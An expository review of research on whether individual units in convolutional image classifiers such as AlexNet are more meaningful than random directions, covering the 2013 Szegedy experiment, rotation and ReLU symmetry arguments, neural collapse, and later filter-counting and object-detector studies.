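# Are single units special in the earlier layers of a neural network? The 2013 random-direction finding and its later tests

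## What it would mean for a single unit to be special

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by computing several intermediate lists of numbers. Each list belongs to a layer, and each number in it is the value of one unit. Training sets the weights that connect the layers, and nobody decides in advance what any unit will stand for, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned. They often take one unit at a time, find the inputs that give it the highest values, and see what those inputs have in common. Some units found this way respond to table lamps, others to bicycle wheels.

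The method assumes that single units are a good place to look for meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) disputed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reporting that random mixtures of a network's high-level units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If this were true of every layer, a unit would be an arbitrary axis in the space of activations, and what it responds to would be accidental. Later researchers tested the claim in other layers and other kinds of network, but they did not all mean the same thing by a unit being special.

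### Layers, units and directions

Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, an image classifier. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The usual names for them run from conv1 to fc8, and Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, give the sizes:

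| Layer | Kind | Units | Values per unit for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | convolutional | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| conv2 | convolutional | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| conv3 | convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | convolutional | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 | 1 |
| fc7 | fully connected (penultimate) | 4,096 | 1 |
| fc8 | output | 1,000 | 1 |

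A convolutional layer slides each of its filters across the image, so one filter yields a whole grid of values, called a channel. A neuron in a fully connected layer yields one value for the whole image. Here, as in Li and colleagues' work, "unit" means a channel in a convolutional layer or a neuron in a fully connected layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead counted every grid position as a separate neuron, which gives conv5 43,264 neurons rather than 256 units. The penultimate layer, fc7, feeds the 1,000 outputs directly. The hidden layers before it, conv1 to fc6, are the intermediate layers.

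The activation vector φ(x) lists the values of all the units in one layer for an input x. At fc7 that is 4,096 numbers; at conv5 it is 256 numbers for each grid position. A direction v in such a layer is a list of weights, one per unit, and its value for the input is the weighted sum

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x).

A single unit is the special case with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. These directions make up the natural basis. For a random direction, the experimenter draws all the weights at random, usually scaling them so that their squares add up to 1. The typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, which is 1/16 at conv5 and 1/64 at fc7. A random direction at fc7 therefore combines small contributions from nearly all 4,096 units. It is a good comparison for a single unit because no one unit dominates it and both are measured on the same layer and the same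 images.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

One might expect that if units mattered, scrambling them would make the network worse. It need not. Write the network as g(f(x)), where f runs from the image up to some layer and g runs from there to the output. Let Q be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that QᵀQ leaves every vector as it was. The rotated activations r = Qf(x) mix all the units of the layer together. Now define a new upper half, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). It follows that

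g′(r) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this identity in their conv5 experiment in *Network Dissection*, and wrote that the rotated representation has "exactly the same discriminative power" as the original.

At fc6 the change requires no extra step. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by its weight matrix W, and W(Qᵀr) = (WQᵀ)r, so replacing W with WQᵀ undoes the rotation. At conv5 the change takes slightly more work, because the next step is pooling, which keeps the largest value of each channel in a small neighbourhood, and g′ has to undo the rotation first.

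So neither accuracy nor anything else that depends only on the output can show whether the units are special. A linear classifier trained on the layer's activations can't show it either, because if the weights w work on f(x), the weights Qw work equally well on r.

### What an activation function changes

That argument concerns rotating the activations after the layer has computed them. Each hidden layer of AlexNet computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies an activation function to each sum. The function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, its result depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the sums before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating the activations after it.

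Two units are enough to see it. Suppose their sums for some image are (1, −1).

- ReLU first gives (1, 0). A rotation by 45° anticlockwise then gives about (0.71, 0.71).
- The rotation first gives about (1.41, 0). ReLU then changes nothing, and the result stays (1.41, 0).

The next layer's weights can't make up for the difference. Suppose a second image has sums (0, −2). In the original network, ReLU turns the first image into (1, 0) and the second into (0, 0), so later layers can tell them apart. If the rotation comes before ReLU, the second image becomes (1.41, −1.41) and then, after ReLU, (1.41, 0), which is the same as the first image's output. Later layers then receive the same input for both images, so no choice of weights can separate them.

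In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps "pass through" different activation functions. A map passes through if applying it before the function is equivalent to applying some invertible linear map after it. For ReLU, these maps are permutations of the units combined with positive rescalings of each one. For the sigmoid, an older, S-shaped function, they are only the permutations. Without an activation function, every invertible linear map passes through. So with ReLU, the order and scale of the units are arbitrary, but the axes are not. *Relative Representations* (2024) restates the result for GELU too, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, with permutations and rescalings again the only candidates.

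Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small five-layer image classifier, trained to about 87% accuracy. They applied either a random permutation with positive rescaling or a random rotation to the values entering a ReLU. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The rotated networks lost clearly more accuracy than the permuted and rescaled ones. This result agrees with the algebra, but the experiment didn't test what any of the units represent.

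### A privileged basis and its limits

The term for this asymmetry, a "privileged basis", comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A layer has a privileged basis when something about the architecture, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate, makes the basis directions special and may encourage features to line up with them. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, have no privileged basis. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings are multiplied by M⁻¹, the coordinates change but the model behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of an embedding to mean anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues say that the units of convolutional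 networks have a privileged basis, as do the neurons in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They group the transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output, with word embeddings.

By this definition, fc7 and conv5 have a privileged basis, since both end in a ReLU. Therefore, if the 2013 finding about high-level units is correct, something other than the lack of a privileged basis must keep meaningful directions from lining up with individual units.

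A privileged basis creates an incentive for features to align with units, but Elhage and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee alignment and that features often don't align. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) treats even the incentive as a hypothesis. That seems right, because the algebra proves that ReLU distinguishes the axes but not that training makes use of the distinction. A network could store its features along mutually perpendicular directions that lie between the axes, or it could store more features than it has units, in which case some features must share units.

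Dropout acts on single units in AlexNet, but it may well make them less special. During training, it sets the output of each neuron in fc6 and fc7 to zero with probability 0.5, so that, as Krizhevsky and colleagues explain, no neuron can rely on the presence of particular others. A network trained this way also benefits from keeping several copies of anything important. As one hypothesis for why single neurons come to respond to several unrelated things, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) suggests that this noise leads the network to spread a feature over many neurons instead of giving it one.

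Conversely, the architecture gives no reason for any coordinate of the residual stream to stand out, yet some coordinates hold extreme values in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Because the architecture can mislead in both directions, one has to measure whether units are special in a trained network.

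### Three things one can measure

A unit is special, in the sense that experiments can test, if it differs from random directions in the same layer on a stated measure. Researchers have used three kinds of measure.

One way a unit could be special is by being more interpretable than other directions. To test this, an experimenter scores how well units and random directions match something a person would recognise. Bau and colleagues set out two rival hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts turn up in most directions, and the units are interpretable only because they are directions like any other. The second is that such matches are rare, and training has converged on a special basis that puts them on the units. Because of the rotation identity, the two sets of axes describe networks that perform identically, so a difference in score cannot come from one of them being a better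 classifier.

A second measure is recurrence, meaning whether a unit in one network has a counterpart in another network with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so the experimenter first has to pair them up, for instance by how closely their values correlate over many images, as Li and colleagues did. If the axes were arbitrary, each training run would probably settle on its own mixture, and close one-to-one matches would be hard to explain. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge what a unit means.

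A unit could also be special in its causal role. To test this, an experimenter intervenes on the unit, for example by setting it to zero while the network processes an image, and records how the output changes. The unit has a separable role if removing it damages one ability and leaves the rest mostly intact. It counts as privileged only if removing it does this more selectively than removing a random direction. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that the network uses the unit, and a network presumably uses most directions a little.

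The three measures don't have to agree. A unit might reappear in every training run but respond to a pattern people have no word for. Another might track faces very well while the later layers hardly use its value. A result on one measure is therefore only weak evidence about the others, and much of the apparent disagreement over single units comes from comparing results on different measures.

### Local and distributed codes

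This distinction is easy to confuse with an older one between local and distributed codes. In a local code, a single unit is enough to signal a single thing. The extreme case is a one-hot code, where exactly one unit is on for each thing. In a distributed code, one has to read several units together, but this does not imply that the units are arbitrary.

In a hypothetical layer with three units, a wheel turns on units 1 and 2, a leaf turns on units 2 and 3, and a face turns on units 1 and 3. No unit identifies anything alone, so the code is distributed, and each unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things. A test of interpretability might well score all three units poorly. But the units would still recur if a second network trained from scratch learned the same three pairings. Setting unit 2 to zero would also weaken the signals for wheels and leaves but not faces, while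 removing a random direction, which mixes all three units, would typically disturb all three signals.

In real layers, units can be more or less special, and the useful measure is how many units a feature involves. Elhage and colleagues call a representation partially basis-aligned when every feature direction is sparse, with most of its weights at zero, and they note that this too requires a privileged basis. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction when comparing networks. They call a code slightly distributed if a few units of one network are enough to predict a unit of another, and fully distributed if the prediction takes a dense mixture of the whole layer. In a fully distributed code, each unit is just one of many axes that span the space. Only this case resembles the 2013 picture, because a feature spread over three of 256 units is still much closer to the natural basis than a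 random direction is.

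## The 2013 experiment: single units against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013 and last revised it in February 2014. It became famous for its other finding, adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network mislabel them. The experiment on units takes up one short section, which uses one procedure on two networks and includes four figures.

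### Ranking images along a direction

The procedure starts from the usual way of inspecting a unit, which is to look at the inputs that give it the highest values. Szegedy and colleagues wrote this as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for x in I.

Here I is a set of images the network did not see in training, and eᵢ is the direction of unit i alone, so "arg max" picks the image where that unit's value is highest. In practice, researchers keep several of the images with the highest values and show them in a row.

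For the comparison they replaced eᵢ with a random direction v:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, for x in I.

To test a random direction v, one sorts the held-out images the same way, by their value along v, and looks at the highest-ranked ones. If single units are especially meaningful, their rows of images should make more sense than the rows for random directions.

The first run used a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set as I. The second used AlexNet and the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. For each network, one figure shows four rows for single units and another shows four rows for random directions. The authors captioned every row with the property they saw in it:

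| Network | Rows for single units | Rows for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke; upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

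Without the column headings, it would be hard to tell which captions belong to units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting φ(x), and that in the high layers meaning is found in the space of activations rather than in the individual units.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" draws support from work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors (also called word embeddings). In the space of these vectors, the step from "man" to "king" is close to the step from "woman" to "queen", so a direction can encode a relation between words. The vectors are also stable only up to a rotation, so individual coordinates are unlikely to have a meaning.

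The analogy with word vectors is limited because they have no privileged basis, whereas AlexNet's hidden layers do. Mikolov's directions also aren't random, since they come from subtracting one word's vector from another's. They show that some directions off the axes carry meaning, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a randomly drawn direction will.

### Which layer the figures show

Szegedy and colleagues never say outright which layer they examined. They refer to "high level units" in the abstract, and in the introduction they question the assumption that the units of "the last feature layer" form a distinguished basis. But they define φ(x) as the activations of "some layer", and neither the text on AlexNet nor the captions of its figures name the layer.

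In AlexNet the best candidate is fc7, the penultimate layer. It fits the introduction, the abstract and the formula, which treats φ(x) as one list of numbers per image, as a fully connected layer provides. At conv5 each channel has a grid of values for every image, so the authors would have had to pick a position or combine positions before ranking the images, and they describe no such step. fc6 would suit the formula equally well, but it isn't the last feature layer. So the AlexNet figures are probably evidence about fc7, and there is no good reason to read them as evidence about a convolutional layer.

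It is harder to tell which network the MNIST run used. Szegedy and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but their list of MNIST networks contains only a fully connected classifier and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Readers therefore can't tell how many units the layer had or how far it was from the output. Szegedy and colleagues also don't say how they drew the random weights or whether they took the activations before or after the activation function.

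The missing details matter because the paper's conclusions differ in scope. Its claim that meaning lies in the space covers only the high layers. Elsewhere, the paper says the result puts into question whether networks disentangle factors of variation across coordinates, without limiting this to any layer. An experiment on fc7 alone can't support that broader conclusion.

### How much sixteen captioned rows can show

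The experiment includes no measurements. The paper reports no scores, no raters who judged the rows without knowing where they came from, and no estimate of how coherent a row would look by chance. The abstract claims that "various methods of unit analysis" reveal no distinction between units and random combinations, but the section on units contains only this one method.

They also don't explain how they picked the rows. They state under their figure of adversarial images that the examples were chosen strictly at random, with no selection afterwards, but they don't say this about the figures for units.

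Even if the selection was fair and every caption is right, the sample is too small to show that units and random directions are equally good. If only 47% of random directions in AlexNet gave a coherent row, four random draws would still all be coherent about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The figures could therefore look the same even if nearly all units gave coherent rows and far fewer random directions did. They support the claim that random directions often give coherent rows, but showing that units do no better would require counting how often each gives one.

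Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a different problem when he presented the paper to a reading group there in November 2014. In his slides, published in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he pointed out that people are very good at finding a theme in a random collection. His example came from *Human Rademacher Complexity*, a 2009 paper by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. He asked how much meaning people would read into a random set of as many images as there are in a row of the figures.

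The 2013 experiment did not include a comparison row of images drawn at random, without using the network. Without one, we can't tell whether units and random directions both pick out something real or whether the viewer reads a theme into the images in both cases.

The objection applies much more strongly to some captions than to others. "Spread shapes" and "postures" are so loose that a determined viewer might find them in many random rows. On MNIST, "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" would cover six of the ten digits (0, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8) on a generous reading. But viewers don't see dogs where there are none. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so eight photographs drawn at random from the validation set would all show dogs roughly once in 23 million draws. At least two of the four random directions in AlexNet therefore picked out something that was actually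 in the images, though this doesn't tell us how random directions compare with units.

Shalizi thought that if a coherent row is easy to get, it is equally poor evidence for a random direction and for a unit.

Before 2013, researchers took coherent top images as a sign that a unit represented something, usually without comparing them with anything. The 2013 experiment compared them with the top images for random directions. Whatever its flaws, it showed that coherent top images alone can't establish that a unit is special.

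Shalizi also recorded a suggestion from Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience, that the images picked out by units might be more "prototypical" than those picked out by random directions. Two rows of images can both show white flowers, with typical flowers in one and unusual ones in the other. A caption naming the shared theme would not show this difference, but one could measure it, for instance by calculating how far the top images lie from the average activation vector of their class.

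### Why the penultimate layer makes the test easy to pass

The output layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the penultimate units and adding a constant. Training therefore pushes images of one class towards a common region of the penultimate layer, where a weighted sum can separate them from the rest. If these regions are compact enough, a random direction will give coherent rows regardless of how individual units behave.

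In a hypothetical layer of 100 units in a network that classifies digits, each digit has ten units of its own. When the network receives a 3, the ten units for 3 have the value 1 and the other ninety have the value 0. The class means, which are the average activation vectors for each digit, are perpendicular because no two digits share a unit. After a ReLU, no value is negative, so class means can be exactly perpendicular only if no two classes share an active unit.

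Now draw a random direction v, with a typical weight of 0.1. Its value for a 3 is the sum of the ten weights on the units for 3, and such a sum typically has a size of about 0.32. One draw might give:

| Digit | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value along v | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.47 |

Real images of a digit scatter around the class mean. For an image x of class c with mean μ_c,

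⟨φ(x), v⟩ = ⟨μ_c, v⟩ + ⟨φ(x) − μ_c, v⟩.

The first term is the number in the table, and the second is the scatter along v. Suppose the scatter is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.03, and there are 1,000 images of each digit. The 8 with the highest value along v then reaches about 0.42. Nearly every 3 lies above that, so the top row for v consists entirely of 3s.

The clusters don't have to be this tight, because the procedure uses only the extreme images. With three times the scatter, the 3s and 8s overlap heavily along v, but the top ten images are still all 3s, because the tenth-highest 3 lies at about 0.72 and the highest 8 at about 0.61.

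A single unit from the group for 3 also gives a row of 3s. Yet these units are about as special as units can be, since each responds to only one digit, while v has a different value for each of the ten. A unit separates 3s from everything else by 1, and v separates them from 8s by only 0.19, but a row of top-ranked images doesn't show the margin. If we rotated this layer's activations at random, its new axes would be random directions too, and their rows would usually still show one digit each, so the test gives the same result whether or not the units are special.

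Sometimes two classes nearly tie for first place, and the row mixes them. Near-ties are more common with 1,000 classes. The mixture may still look coherent if the tied classes resemble each other, as two breeds of white dog would.

The MNIST captions don't fit this account perfectly. They describe strokes rather than name digits, so the rows probably mixed several digits. The class means of digits that share strokes may have been close together, or the layer may have been further from the output than the introduction implies.

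### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined how compact class clusters become in real networks. They trained 480 image classifiers across three architectures and seven datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and called this period the terminal phase. In practice, they dated its start to 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets.

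During the terminal phase they observed four changes in the penultimate layer and the classifier that reads it, which together they named neural collapse:

- The activation vectors of each class draw together around the class mean, until the variation within a class is negligible beside the variation between classes.
- The class means, measured from the average of all of them, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as such an arrangement allows.
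- The weights for each class in the output layer line up with the mean of that class.
- The network's decision comes to match a simple rule: choose the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). The angle is about 96° with ten classes and barely more than 90° with 1,000.

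The perpendicular means in the digit example have the same geometry, because subtracting the overall average μ_G from ten perpendicular vectors of equal length makes the cosine between any two of the resulting vectors exactly −1/9. This centring subtracts the same amount, ⟨μ_G, v⟩, from every image's value along v, so the ranking doesn't change. In a fully collapsed layer, almost any random direction would therefore rank the images of one class above all others.

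Neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues define it, allows the whole arrangement to have any orientation relative to the axes, so it doesn't determine how the units relate to the classes. This is consistent with the 2013 conclusion that the space carries the meaning, but it leaves open whether the units are special as well.

The link from neural collapse to the 2013 figures is an inference. Papyan and colleagues measured the geometry of the class means but did not rank images along random directions. There are also three reasons to be cautious about applying their results to AlexNet.

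Papyan and colleagues studied VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which are later architectures than AlexNet, and trained them without dropout or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Krizhevsky and colleagues used both for AlexNet and stopped after about 90 passes through the data, whereas Papyan's ImageNet networks trained for 300. AlexNet may therefore never have entered the terminal phase. It could still have partly collapsed, since *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that the features of collapse appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually.

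Papyan and colleagues also measured how the clusters tightened on training images, while the 2013 rows contain held-out images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Papyan and colleagues' accuracy results suggest that the gap is large on ImageNet, where their VGG network ended at 50% test accuracy. If its decisions on test images roughly follow the nearest-mean rule, about half of those images lie closest to the mean of a wrong class. The same architecture reached 99.6% on MNIST, so the account based on tight clusters is much more plausible for digits than for photographs. For AlexNet, the account depends on the procedure using only extreme images and on many wrong classes being closely related to the right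 one.

If random directions look meaningful because images cluster by class, the effect should weaken in layers further from the output, where images of one class still differ in pose, background and texture. A member of Shalizi's audience asked about the hidden layers of convolutional networks in 2014, and Bau and colleagues later used a rotation test to quantify the comparison between single units and random directions at conv5.

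## How many filters it takes to recognise an object at conv5

A unit's top images show only its strongest responses. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) measured the whole range of responses at conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They were looking for "grandmother cells", neuroscience's term for hypothetical neurons that respond only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. The equivalent in a network would be a filter that responds strongly to every cat and to nothing else.

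### Scoring a filter on every image

Agrawal and colleagues ran an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labelled boxes around objects of 20 classes. After pooling, each conv5 filter gives a 6 × 6 grid of values. They kept only the largest value in each grid, which gave 256 numbers per object, one for each filter. Discarding the positions matters little for recognition, as it lowered the mean score on PASCAL image classification only from 65.6% to 62.5%.

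To score one filter as a cat detector, they sorted all the boxes by the filter's value. At any point in this list, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that contain cats, and recall is the share of all cats found by then. Average precision averages the precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect grandmother cell would score 100%.

A filter's top images give almost no information about its recall. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 cats and a filter's top ten images are all cats. Precision over those ten images is 100%, but recall is 1%, and the other 990 cats could be anywhere in the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues raised this objection to methods that judge a filter by its strongest inputs, and it also applies to the 2013 figures. One direction could rank nearly all white dogs first and another only a handful, yet both would produce a coherent row of top images.

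For most classes, even the five best filters lost precision quickly at modest recall. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters that came close to detecting the class on their own.

### From one filter to a hundred

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 values and sorted the filters by the size of their weights. They trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, then on the top 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. For a selection of classes, the table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision that all 256 achieve together, in the network trained only on ImageNet:

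| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Television | 2 | 25 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues say that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance. That fits the network they trained further on PASCAL, where 11 of the 20 classes fall in this range. In the network trained only on ImageNet, eight classes fall in this range and nine need 45 or more filters.

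The counts are approximate. Agrawal and colleagues tried no subset sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100, so a class with a count of 100 might need as few as 81 filters. Sorting by weight also may not find the smallest sufficient set, because the classifier may split the weight between two filters that respond almost identically, and both would then rank too low. The single filter for "person" is less impressive than it looks, because even a random ranking has an average precision close to the class's share of the boxes, and people are the most common objects in PASCAL.

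They also compared the 50 highest-weighted filters for each pair of classes. Two random sets of 50 would share about ten filters. They found little overlap, with more between related classes, and took this as further evidence that the code is distributed. This inference is doubtful, because overlap would also be low if each class had its own group of filters, like the ten units per digit in the earlier example.

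Agrawal and colleagues repeated the count at fc7 in their supplement. In the network trained only on ImageNet, a single neuron reached 50% for seven of the 20 classes, and no class needed more than 40 of the 4,096 neurons to reach 90%. That is a much smaller share of the layer than at conv5. Yet fc7 is probably the layer where Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random directions. The two results are compatible, because if images cluster by class at fc7, 40 random directions might separate the classes about as well as 40 chosen neurons.

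### Parts, objects and scenes

A layer can use many filters to represent one kind of thing (a distributed code) and a single filter to represent another (a local code). PASCAL's classes are whole objects, so a test that uses them can miss filters that detect parts. For example, a filter that responded to every wheel and nothing else would detect wheels perfectly but cars poorly, because it would also respond to bicycles and buses.

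In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found many such filters by eye, using a tool they built to display every channel of a near copy of AlexNet while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. They found the representations on some layers "surprisingly local", with detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces on conv4 and conv5. Channel 151 of conv5 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, despite changes in scale, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces or text, so the network must have learned to detect them as a step towards recognising other things.

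Yosinski and colleagues did not count how many channels behaved like this, and they noted that not all of them correspond to natural parts. One of their examples also shows the problem with top images. The nine images that most activate channel 2 of conv5 suggest that it detects dog faces, and none of them contains a flower, but the live display showed that the channel also responds to flowers on a blanket.

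Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, counted the units that detected objects in a network with AlexNet's architecture, trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 image segments that activated it most, named the common theme and marked the segments that didn't fit. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the segments. After the pooling step that follows conv5, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, although the network's training included no object labels.

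The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, because one kind of object appears in many kinds of scene. The same units can therefore form a fairly local code for objects such as lamps and beds and a distributed code for scenes such as bedrooms.

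Their results also suggest why a unit with coherent top images can have low recall. Six units detected lamps, each tuned to a particular type, and nine detected people at different scales or doing different things. A unit tuned to one type of lamp could have lamps in all of its top 60 images and still miss most lamps. Agrawal and colleagues would count it as a weak lamp detector, while Zhou and colleagues would count it as an object detector.

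### Learned combinations against the best filter

The 20 PASCAL classes are a narrow test. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested all five convolutional layers of AlexNet on 1,189 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts and scenes. The images came from Broden, a labelled collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection, their method of matching units to concepts. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single filter with a learned combination of all the filters in the layer.

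One task was to mark where in the image the concept appears, which they could test for the 682 concepts with outlines. They gave each filter k a threshold Tₖ that its activation Aₖ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. A single filter marks the positions where it exceeds its threshold. The combination marks a position according to

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]),

where the bracket is 1 if filter k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Positions above ½ count as the concept. The score is intersection over union: the area that both the prediction and the true outline cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The other task was to classify whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, using each filter's average activation. For both tasks, they chose the filters and weights on one set of images and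 scored them on another.

The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's location | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single filter is a special case of a combination, so a combination with ideal weights could never do worse. The exceptions mostly reflect failures of training, although the first row may look as if single filters catch up in deeper layers. Fong and Vedaldi traced the exceptions to concepts with very few examples and to very small objects, which are especially hard to mark in the coarse grids of later layers.

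Combinations of filters improved on single filters by a factor of two to four at the last convolutional layers of networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels. Fong and Vedaldi interpret the larger improvement as a sign of a more distributed code. The best single filter also missed many images altogether, often because its activation never passed the threshold.

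Combining some of the conv5 filters was enough to recognise a concept. Performance on the location task peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, performance was close to its best with about 15 filters for scenes, and levelled off by 50 for most other categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which presents a later method for vision networks, uses the 16-filter version as one of its baselines.

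Concepts also shared filters. Filter 66 of conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It counts as encoding one concept if the list of concepts includes "farm animal's torso" and three if each animal's torso is listed separately, so the number of concepts per filter depends partly on the list.

### The dispute over object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that Zhou's label is too strong. They measured 233 conv5 filters and several thousand neurons from fc6 and fc7 on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. No unit responded more strongly to every image in one class than to any image outside it.

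Their most vivid example is neuron 1199 of fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% threshold. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the neuron at all. Neuron 255 of fc7 had the best recall at perfect precision, but only 8% of the Monarchs activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch image did. At conv5, the most precise filter had 77 images of one class among its top 100.

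Some of their other figures sound worse than they are. When they set the threshold for neuron 1199 that best balances hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. But only about one image in 580 is a Monarch, so about 85% of the images above the threshold would be non-Monarchs even for a neuron that responded to every Monarch and just 1% of the other images. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a correct response to an unlabelled object in the background counts as an error.

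Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthetic images optimised to activate each unit and asked whether the images for that unit had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the conv5 filters, compared with 59.3% of the output units. The conv5 figure is far below Zhou's count, but Zhou's workers saw real photographs and judged a network trained on scenes. Gale's volunteers also had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

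Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a matter of terminology. They suggest that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in images of Monarchs than in other images. If so, the neuron might be an excellent detector of that feature even though it detects butterflies poorly.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort artificial 500-bit strings into ten classes. They called a unit local if its values for one class didn't overlap with its values for the others. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units were local, but far fewer were when the output was a one-hot code, as it is in ImageNet classifiers. They therefore expected local codes in the middle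 and higher layers of deep networks but not in the penultimate layer.

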